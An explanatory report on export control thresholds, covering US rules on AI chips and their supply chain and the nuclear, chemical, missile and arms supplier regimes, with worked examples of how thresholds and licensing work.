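# Export control thresholds for AI chips and the suppliers they depend on

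## What is a technical threshold in an export control list, and who makes AI chips?

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply such controls to weapons and to commercial goods that could help a foreign army or weapons programme. They usually use a control list of items that firms may not export to some destinations without a licence (a permit for a particular sale or set of sales). Many entries combine a type of good with a numerical threshold, such as the range of a missile, the bandwidth of an oscilloscope or the speed of a computer chip. A product that crosses the threshold needs a licence, while a similar product that does not cross it often needs none.

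A well-known example is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States rates such chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. In the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy of the American list, entry 3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. To ship the H100 to China, Nvidia therefore needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules. After BIS revised the entry in October 2023, Nvidia named the H100, the older A100 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, among the products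 that needed licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023). Complete systems containing any of these chips also needed licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies can approve exports that require a licence, and they review each application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, they approve only exceptional cases, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale with no presumption either way. Advanced AI chips for China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and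 AMD's MI325X as examples and included less advanced chips, a description that fits the H100. An exporter selling to China therefore now needs a licence at 4,800 TPP and should expect a refusal at 21,000. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so the same chip shipped to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

Even an approved sale may not go through. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H100-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no public reason. The Chinese government had meanwhile restricted imports of the H200.

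### Controls on the item, the user and the use

Entry 3A090 is an item control, because it depends on what the product is. The destination then determines whether a listed item needs a licence. Advanced AI chips needed one for about 45 countries after BIS added five in November 2026, according to a law-firm summary, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Goods that are subject to American export law but not on the list, such as rifles made before 1890, are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

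An end-user control depends on who receives the product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies and organisations, and an exporter may need a licence to sell them even ordinary goods. An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first general American rule on AI chips, combined an item control on the chips with an end-use control on certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. A component below the chip threshold may therefore still need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into such a machine. Many countries also have a catch-all control, which extends the licence requirement to unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user.

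In practice governments mix these types. Since November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the operator will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia or certain other restricted countries. BIS set the limit at 12 million TPP in total, about as much as 750 H100s can supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit applies to the computing power that a customer can use rather than the speed of one chip. Two data centres in the same city could order identical chips, and only the one with large Chinese customers would trigger the requirement.

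### Why governments choose a measurable line

AI chips are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Controls on such goods are much older than AI chips. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that exchange information on transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of them. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in 2022, it cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state uses civilian industry to modernise its armed forces. BIS (2023) gave the same reason when it tightened the rules a year later.

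Inspecting a dual-use good does not reveal what it will be used for. An H100 carries out the same multiplications whether its owner is recommending videos or analysing satellite photographs of an airfield. A threshold is a compromise between a total ban, which would stop a large civilian trade, and no control, which would leave the military free to buy. Officials examine sales of only the faster products, assuming that these matter most to a military buyer. The assumption may be wrong in a given case, since a hospital can want a fast chip and a weapons laboratory can make do with a slow one.

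Companies can apply a numerical threshold more precisely than a verbal description of dangerous products. The American controls began without a published threshold. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that the requirement also covered other Nvidia chips with performance "roughly equivalent to the A100". An engineer planning a new chip cannot tell from that phrase how much slower it must be to avoid the requirement. With a threshold of 4,800 TPP, engineers at Nvidia and at competitors the government never contacted can calculate whether a chip reaches the limit before they finish designing it.

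Exporters can therefore classify their own goods, so the government doesn't have to examine every product on the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells exporters to take the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its published material and compare the result with the threshold. Nvidia's *Export Regulations* page lets customers look up the control list number it assigns to each product, though Nvidia warns that the user remains responsible for obeying the law.

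Officials can also check a chip against a technical threshold in ways they cannot check a buyer's intentions. A customs officer has no practical way to test a processor at a border post but can, at least in principle, compare the model number on the shipping papers with the published specification. Licensing staff have more information, because applicants must submit purchase orders for the chips under the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. For sales to China under the January 2026 policy, an independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm its speed and memory bandwidth.

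This is also the main reason for controlling the seller instead of watching the buyer. Nvidia is a single company under American jurisdiction. It keeps sales records and has a large business to lose if it breaks the law. A buyer in China is outside that jurisdiction, and American inspectors cannot enter its buildings at will. It may resell the chips, rent them out over a network, or switch them from advertising to military research without moving them.

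The conditions that BIS attached to case-by-case review suggest how much work it takes to monitor a buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the site's physical security, obtain the buyer's procedures for screening customers, and supply a list of intended remote users from seven countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass an AI model's trained parameters to an undisclosed user without permission. Nearly all of this information comes from the buyer, and a dishonest buyer could falsify much of it. BIS still collects it through the exporter, over whom it has legal power. The November 2026 rule also acts through the supplier. If a foreign data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knew a licence was necessary.

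Control at the point of sale is weaker when more firms can make the product, because a refused buyer may find another seller. Making an AI chip takes a long chain of firms in several countries rather than a single maker.

### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no factory that could manufacture it. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor first developed for drawing images. AMD and Intel, also American, design competing GPUs. GPUs suit AI because an AI model's main work is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of the required multiplications at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* In 2017 Nvidia added special circuits for this work, called Tensor Cores. Each first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and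 add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 combined multiply-and-add steps of the kind that TPP counts.

Chip designers depend on electronic design automation software because a chip can have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand. The software turns a description of what the circuit should do into a physical layout and checks the layout for errors, which are very expensive to correct after manufacturing begins. The leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both in the United States.

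The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which has adapted some of its manufacturing processes for Nvidia's GPUs. Samsung in South Korea also runs a foundry business. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies.

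TSMC in turn buys its manufacturing equipment from other firms. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer through a mask, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones. Applied Materials, an American company, is a leading supplier of machines that add and remove thin layers of material. A lithography machine can expose only a certain area at a time, which limits the size of a single die. As Nvidia's dies approached this limit, the company began joining more than one die in a single GPU with its Blackwell generation in 2024. Smaller dies also tend to give the foundry a higher share of working chips.

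A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are leading producers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit calculations doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. As that gap widens, the supply of fast memory matters more. The United States now controls HBM as a separate item, in its own paragraph of 3A090.

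The packager mounts the processor and the memory on a common base, connects them and tests the result. TSMC itself does much of this work for Nvidia, and ASE, another Taiwanese company, is a large independent packager.

A control based on speed is hard to apply to foundries and packagers, because they don't necessarily know how fast the chips they handle will run. BIS therefore requires a foundry or packager that wants to export a logic chip made with an advanced process to presume that the chip falls under 3A090. It can rebut the presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. It can also show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, as long as the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries, or an approved packager does so. A foundry can estimate the transistor count from the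 area of the die and the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. In November 2026 BIS restricted these options for chips whose designers are in China and several other countries.

After packaging, companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta assemble the chips into servers, adding ordinary processors, network connections, power supplies and cooling. The servers then go to a data centre, where an operator such as Microsoft or Amazon provides electricity and links thousands of chips so they can work on one task. Many operators rent this capacity to customers over the internet, so a customer in Beijing can use a chip in another country without anyone exporting it to China. BIS meant to close this gap with its limit of 12 million TPP.

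The United States set the threshold of 4,800 TPP, but making a chip above it depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose governments have their own export laws and commercial interests. China has its own processors and encourages its technology companies to use them. The makers of these processors have no reason to observe an American limit, so it is unclear whether the threshold can be effective.

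## How do the nuclear, chemical, missile and arms control lists work?

In 1949 the United States and its allies in Western Europe set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. They soon extended the controls to China. CoCom met in Paris, had no founding treaty and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. The members kept one list for arms, one for nuclear goods and one for industrial goods with military uses. A government generally needed every other member's agreement to sell a sensitive listed item to a communist country. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

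No group since then has let its members veto one another's sales. Five looser supplier regimes operate today. Each is an informal group of exporting states that adopt a common control list and coordinate their licensing.

| Regime | Began | What it lists | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material, and equipment made for handling it | 39 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Similar nuclear items, plus dual-use goods | 48 |
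| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles, drones, and their parts and materials | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 |

### How the five regimes began

The Zangger Committee was set up to define a phrase in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970. Under Article III.2, a member may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for it. A similar condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing such material, but the treaty does not define those words. From 1971 to 1974, fifteen supplier states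 met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). They also wanted common conditions of sale, so that exporters could compete fairly. Their list became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers the safeguards requirement. The committee, which includes Russia and China, is open only to NPT members that can supply listed items.

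In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London to discuss stricter conditions on nuclear exports. The group included France, an important supplier that was missing from the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published its guidelines, with its own trigger list, in 1978.

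The group then did almost nothing until 1991, according to its own account, published as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It revived after evidence emerged that Iraq, an NPT member, had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the trigger list. The members therefore met in Warsaw in 1992 and adopted a second list for dual-use goods. They also agreed to supply trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just the imported items.

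NSG members decide by consensus whether to admit a government. They consider whether it can supply listed goods, or at least have them pass through its territory, and whether it follows the guidelines, has export control laws that give effect to them, and belongs to the NPT or an equivalent agreement. Members can also make exceptions for outsiders. Since 2008, their policy has allowed exports to India's safeguarded civilian nuclear facilities, although India is outside the NPT.

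The Australia Group also arose from a failure of ordinary trade controls. Iraq made the chemical weapons it used against Iran in the 1980s partly with chemicals and equipment bought from Western firms. Australia convened the first meeting in 1985 so that exporting countries could align their licensing. The group's lists now cover precursors (chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons), dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the equipment for producing them.

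The Group of Seven founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrain the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They later extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. The regime covers rockets and unmanned aircraft but not manned aircraft, which can carry the same weapons. It had grown to 35 members by the time WorldECR, a trade publication, published *Ringing the changes*, a report on one of the regime's list revisions.

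The Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of CoCom's list in 1996, but it did not keep the veto that CoCom members had over each other's exports. CoCom had aimed its controls at Russia. Wassenaar does not, and Russia was among its founders. Wassenaar has separate lists for munitions and dual-use goods, and it marks some of the dual-use entries as sensitive or very sensitive.

### Purpose or performance

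An entry can define a product by its intended purpose or by what it can do, and the trigger lists mainly use purpose. For example, the American nuclear export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover disc-shaped caps, 75 to 650 millimetres in diameter, that are especially designed or prepared to fit the ends of a gas centrifuge's rotor tube. The caps hold uranium gas inside the tube, which spins to separate the uranium isotopes. Many industrial discs have a diameter in that range, but the entry covers only those designed or prepared for this use. Making a cap a few millimetres wider would not usually exempt it.

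The difficulty is proving the purpose. An official may need the drawings or the contract, and a manufacturer can claim that a part has some innocent use. How much that claim helps depends on the wording. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which contains the regime's full control list, has three levels:

- "Specially designed" equipment has no function or use other than the listed one. If a part made for a missile also works in a tractor, it falls outside the term.
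- "Designed or modified" equipment has properties that fit it for the listed application, but it may have other uses. The annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump, designed for a missile, that could also handle corrosive fluids other than propellant.
- "Usable in" and "capable of" require only that the equipment would work. Any memory circuit built to a military specification counts as capable of operating in a guidance system, whatever its maker had in mind.

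Performance thresholds are more useful for dual-use goods, because a test of purpose would miss a machine designed for civilian customers. The two NSG lists reflect this difference. The trigger list is illustrative, and an item qualifies if it meets the "especially designed or prepared" standard. The dual-use list is definitive, and NSG members word each entry narrowly, with enough technical detail to cover only goods that are significant and controllable, according to the IAEA document.

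The methods also overlap. To be listed, the centrifuge caps must have a certain diameter and be made of certain materials, and many missile entries combine a number with the words "usable in". In November 2025 the Zangger Committee clarified that its controls on heavy water and deuterium, the form of hydrogen in heavy water, apply only to exports for use in nuclear reactors.

### What the numbers separate

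Maraging steel, a very strong alloy with a high nickel content and little carbon, has different thresholds for different weapons. The thresholds are usually based on ultimate tensile strength, the pull that a given cross-section of metal can bear before it breaks, measured in gigapascals (GPa). The American nuclear rules set the threshold for centrifuge parts at 1.95 GPa. A centrifuge separates uranium better at higher speed, but a rotor made of weak metal would break apart. The threshold for aluminium alloys is only 0.46 GPa, because a lighter rotor puts less stress on its own walls. Each threshold separates metals that can survive in a useful centrifuge from other strong metals.

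The missile list covers maraging steel with a strength of at least 1.5 GPa after hardening or 0.9 GPa before it, so a seller can't avoid the control by shipping unhardened steel and leaving the buyer to heat-treat it. The entry applies only to forms that suit a rocket casing, which are sheet, plate and tubing up to 5 millimetres thick and wide tubes with walls up to 50 millimetres thick. It doesn't cover a solid bar of the same alloy. Thin sheet that reaches 1.7 GPa after hardening would fall under the missile entry if it is usable in a listed rocket, but would be too weak to meet the nuclear threshold.

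Volume is a common threshold for production equipment. The missile list covers batch mixers, which rocket makers use to blend solid propellant, if they hold 110 litres or more. To be listed, a mixer must also work under vacuum, control the temperature of its contents and have at least one mixing shaft mounted off centre. The volume threshold separates mixers suited to making large rocket motors from laboratory models, while the other conditions exclude many ordinary industrial mixers. The Australia Group has long used a 20-litre threshold for fermenters, the vessels in which laboratories and factories grow micro-organisms, if they can run without releasing an aerosol. Many research vessels are smaller, but vaccine factories need much larger ones, so the threshold covers a great deal of legitimate trade.

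The missile list covers drones that spray liquids if their spraying system holds more than 20 litres and they can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight. The entry has no minimum range, because a drone that spreads a chemical or biological agent need not fly far. The annex lists pesticide for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol, and a large agricultural drone can fall under the entry.

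All these thresholds leave out items that are almost as useful as the ones they control. A buyer could get a 109-litre mixer instead of a 110-litre one, or order two. Raising or lowering a threshold only changes which items fall just below it.

### The missile line: 500 kg over 300 km

The MTCR's best-known threshold covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The founders took 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple, early-generation nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the distance that would matter in the most compact regions where a country might use one. Systems that meet both thresholds belong to Category I, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles and large engines. Category II covers less sensitive items, including the steel and mixers described above.

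Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports, whatever their purpose. A rocket that launches weather satellites is in the same category as a ballistic missile of equal capability, so it faces the same presumption. Governments may approve Category I exports only on rare occasions. The recipient's government must first give binding assurances about how the item will be used, and the exporting government must take responsibility for ensuring that it is used that way. No member may approve the export of a factory for making Category I items. Category II exports also need a licence, but governments have more discretion over them.

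The definitions of payload and range block several ways a seller might understate a missile's figures to stay below the threshold. Payload is everything the missile can carry or deliver that doesn't keep it in flight. For a ballistic missile with a separating warhead section, this includes the section's own guidance equipment, the fuzes and any decoys, so a seller can't reduce the payload figure by leaving them out. Range is the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. Officials ignore operational restrictions and the reach of data links. If a manufacturer limits a drone to 250 kilometres because its radio link reaches no further, officials still count the full distance its fuel allows.

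A missile flies further with a lighter payload, so a single design can have many combinations of payload and range. The annex therefore requires governments reviewing an export to consider the ability to trade one for the other.

An imaginary missile shows the effect. Suppose that it weighs 1,000 kilograms empty and burns 2,000 kilograms of propellant, and that the exhaust leaves the engine at 2,300 metres per second. Its final speed *v* is

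*v* = 2,300 × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the burn),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If one ignores air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, the maximum range is *v*² divided by 9.81, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared.

| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass after the burn | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kg | 3,400 kg | 1,400 kg | 2,041 m/s | 425 km |
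| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 1,949 m/s | 387 km |
| 900 kg | 3,900 kg | 1,900 kg | 1,654 m/s | 279 km |

A real missile would fly less far, but the pattern would be the same. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the missile in this example as carrying 400 kilograms, which is 100 kilograms below the payload limit, or as carrying 900 kilograms for 279 kilometres, which is below the range limit. The missile would still belong to Category I, because it can carry 500 kilograms for 387 kilometres.

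A smaller version with 1,500 kilograms of propellant would carry 500 kilograms only 259 kilometres. With a 300-kilogram payload, it would fly 317 kilometres. No trade-off between payload and range gets it to both 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, so it stays out of Category I. It still falls into Category II, which includes rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres, however small the payload.

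The annex contains no formula for the trade-off. A heavier warhead may not fit, or the airframe may not support it. Officials therefore need engineering judgement as well as arithmetic, and two governments could disagree about the same missile.

The rule also protects only against misdescription of a whole missile. A buyer could import an engine and build the rest, so engines have their own threshold, based on total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time). Rocket engines and motors usable in Category I missiles are themselves in Category I if their total impulse is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. At the imaginary missile's exhaust speed, burning about 480 kilograms of propellant reaches that figure. Engines and motors with a total impulse from 841,000 up to 1.1 million newton-seconds are in Category II.

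Governments can also change how they apply a threshold that they cannot easily rewrite. In July 2020 the United States began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, partly to increase sales, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. The threshold remained a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, but the United States no longer applied the strong presumption of denial to those drones.

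### What members owe one another

Members of the regimes change their lists by consensus, so one government can block a new entry or keep an obsolete one in place. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes this procedure for the missile annex, and both nuclear groups follow it too. Consensus makes every supplier more likely to accept the result, but it works poorly when members are in conflict. Wassenaar has had great difficulty agreeing on new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Union has begun to bypass such disputes. Its 2025 control list covers some risks that EU members agreed to control but on which the regimes could not reach unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

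An agreed entry has no legal force until governments put it into their own law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) does this for the whole EU, combining the entries of the Australia Group, the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar in one binding list. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives 14 March 2024 as the date of the missile annex behind that update, twenty months before the EU published its new list on 14 November 2025. During such a delay, a firm in one member country may need a licence for something that a competitor elsewhere can still ship without one.

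Countries outside the regimes can also copy the lists. The United Arab Emirates, which belongs to none of the five regimes, adopted the entries of the four large ones in the UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025). A country that copies a list applies the same thresholds to its trade, but it has no say in setting them and no access to the information members share in confidence.

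Each government in the NSG and the MTCR decides on export applications under its own law, and neither regime decides on them as a group. Two members with the same control list could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same customer. If one refuses a sale and the other approves it, the buyer still gets the goods, and only the firm in the country that refused loses money.

The regimes try to prevent this with denial notices and the no-undercut rule. Suppose a company in Germany applies to export a dual-use machine on the NSG list, and the German government refuses because it suspects a nuclear weapons programme. Germany notifies the other members. If the buyer then approaches a Japanese manufacturer, Japan should consult Germany before approving the transfer, so that it can learn why Germany refused. The NSG adopted this procedure for dual-use goods in 1992. MTCR members also share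 information about refusals to ensure that nobody gains a commercial advantage, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The Australia Group has a no-undercut rule too.

The rule delays a competing sale and may embarrass the government that wants to approve it, but it is much weaker than CoCom's veto, because Japan could hear Germany's reasons, disagree and issue the licence. It also applies only after another government has refused, so if the buyer starts with the most permissive supplier, there may be no denial notice to consult about. Wassenaar's version is weaker still, because a member that approves a dual-use sale another member has recently refused only has to notify the others afterwards.

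Catch-all controls deal with goods just below a threshold. Under the MTCR guidelines, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government tells it that the item may be intended for a missile that would deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that already knows of such a use must notify the government, to the extent that national law provides, and the government then decides whether to require a licence. These rules can bring the 109-litre mixer under control. The NSG added a catch-all for nuclear weapons programmes in 2004. Because these controls depend on knowledge, they work best when intelligence services have identified the buyer or the exporter asks questions. A company that sells an unlisted mixer to an unknown trading firm may have no reason to apply for a licence.

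If a member ignores its commitments, for example by licensing an export against the guidelines, the other members can complain, but the regimes provide no penalty. The MTCR guidelines are an informal standard with no treaty behind them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet*, 2017), and the NSG's guidelines are not legally binding either. The Zangger Committee's understandings have no status in international law, although they interpret a treaty obligation that does. Since 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every state to maintain effective export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An exporter that ships listed goods without a licence can face prosecution at home.

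## Why do control lists depend on a few cooperating suppliers?

If every member of a supplier regime refuses the same buyer, the buyer has to look for a seller in a country outside the regime. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for a restricted buyer's ability to get a comparable item from a source outside the controls. It depends more on how much outside producers could still make and sell than on how many of them there are.

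### One buyer and one outside factory

The figures in this example are invented. A buyer wants 100 machines a year of a type on a control list. All the members of the control regime refuse to sell, but a factory in a country outside the regime can make 100 a year at the controlled quality. The table shows how many machines the buyer gets in three situations.

| Outside factory | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
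|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers take all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other customers take 40, so 60 are spare | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Other customers take all 100, but output grows by 20 a year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 300 |

The buyer wanted 500 machines over the five years. It would get 300 from either a factory with 60 a year to spare or a factory that expands, but on different schedules. With the spare capacity, the buyer gets most of what it wants from the first year but is 40 short every year. With the expanding factory, it is severely short at first, but the shortage is gone by the fifth year. A government that wants to hold the buyer back for two or three years would prefer the expanding factory, and one that wants a lasting shortage would prefer the factory with spare capacity.

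Adding outside producers may not help the buyer if other customers take everything they make. Ten such factories would supply it with no machines, while one factory with 100 to spare would supply everything it wants. The spare machines also have to be good enough to fall under the controls. A factory with 500 idle machines just below the threshold helps only a buyer that can use several weaker machines in place of a better one.

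The first row of the table holds only if the outside factory's other customers keep buying from it. If they can buy from the members instead, the factory can drop them and sell all 100 machines to the refused buyer. The members then sell 100 more machines to the customers it dropped, and the refusal has only changed who buys from whom. This switch is unlikely if the factory's main customer is its own country's army, or if the members have no spare capacity.

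### The reward for breaking ranks

When other suppliers refuse to sell, a willing seller can charge more. Suppose each machine costs $8 million to build and normally sells for $10 million, a profit of $2 million. A buyer with no other supplier might pay $18 million, which raises the profit to $10 million. A member that sells anyway keeps this profit, while all the members share the damage to their security.

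A second willing seller would bring the price down, because the buyer could ask each to beat the other's offer. The number of outside sellers therefore affects the price and the conditions of sale even when it doesn't affect the quantity. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) describes how India used such competition in the 1950s, before any nuclear supplier regime existed. France had signed a nuclear agreement with India in 1951 and offered to build a research reactor over five years under French authority. Indian officials let the British know that other governments were interested, without naming them. In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a better reactor and gave India more control over it. India also refused international safeguards on its imported facilities and agreed only to looser arrangements with each seller.

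Stricter enforcement inside a regime can make outside suppliers a bigger problem. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* that better enforcement of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) would mostly increase profits for sellers outside it, such as those in North Korea and China. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned that higher rewards also draw new suppliers into the market. Both arguments assume that demand stays the same, which would not hold if delays caused buyers to lose interest.

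Members are also more likely to cheat when they believe that others are cheating. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom prohibited. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

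The Leningrad shipyard used the Japanese and Norwegian equipment to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. The sale became public in 1987, and the next year the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. CoCom's veto had not stopped the sale because it applied only to sales that a government submitted for approval. The members had also weakened the rules openly. During the détente of the 1970s, they asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and the United States itself allowed a sale of precision grinding machines that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

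### Is it better to admit the outsider?

A regime can respond to an outside seller by admitting it as a member. This removes an outside source of supply but adds a government that can block decisions. Suppose each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposed change in the list. With 7 members, the number that founded the MTCR, the proposal has an 87 per cent chance of passing. With 35, the current number, the chance is 49 per cent. Real governments do not object independently, since allies tend to vote together, but a larger membership still makes agreement less likely. The Arms Control Association concluded that enlargement had made consensus on sensitive issues harder to reach and had apparently lowered the standards for entry.

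With more members, more governments also have to do the routine work. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office found that 65 per cent of MTCR members were not reporting their export denials on time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. A government can't consult another member about a denial it hasn't heard about, so the no-undercut rule doesn't work when denials are reported late.

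By this reasoning, an export control regime gains most from admitting countries with spare capacity to make goods of the controlled quality. Admitting a country that makes nothing on the list adds a veto without removing a source of supply, although it may still be worthwhile if smugglers use that country's ports.

It can even make sense to include a rival in export controls, as the United States did with the Soviet Union in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM, 2023) judged that cooperative nuclear controls were weaker than some governments wanted but proved more stable and successful than attempts to deny conventional technology to a rival. The comparison is not quite fair to CoCom, because both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, while the Soviet Union had no reason to help keep technology from itself.

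### Missiles from inside and outside the MTCR

The Condor II was a ballistic missile that Argentina developed in the 1980s with money and help from Egypt and Iraq. Its designers wanted it to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres, and they relied on companies in West Germany, Italy and other European countries for much of the technology. From 1987, several of these suppliers' governments followed the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Egypt withdrew from the project in 1989. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s, before the missile entered service, and joined the MTCR in 1993.

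Supporters of the MTCR often cite this case, but the Arms Control Association has described the regime's achievements against such missiles as "minimal at best and dubious at worst". Argentina also had large debts, a new civilian government and strong pressure from the United States, and any of these might have ended the project. The case still fits the illustration, because the partners depended on firms in member countries and no outsider was ready to supply an equivalent missile. Iraq still had Scud missiles bought from the Soviet Union, which was outside the MTCR at the time. Iraq extended their range and fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

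China was a much larger outside supplier. In the early 1990s it supplied Pakistan with the M-11, a missile that carries about 800 kilograms a little under 300 kilometres. China maintained that the missile was below the MTCR threshold, but the United States answered that it could fly further with 500 kilograms, which put it in Category I. The US government imposed sanctions on Chinese firms in 1991 and 1993. It lifted the later ones after China agreed in October 1994 not to export missiles with that capability, though Pakistan probably had some M-11s by then.

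In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which help hold a centrifuge's rotor in place as it spins. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 but belonged to neither of the two nuclear supplier groups. The sale became public in 1996, two years before Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. After the disclosure, China promised not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, and the United States imposed no sanctions.

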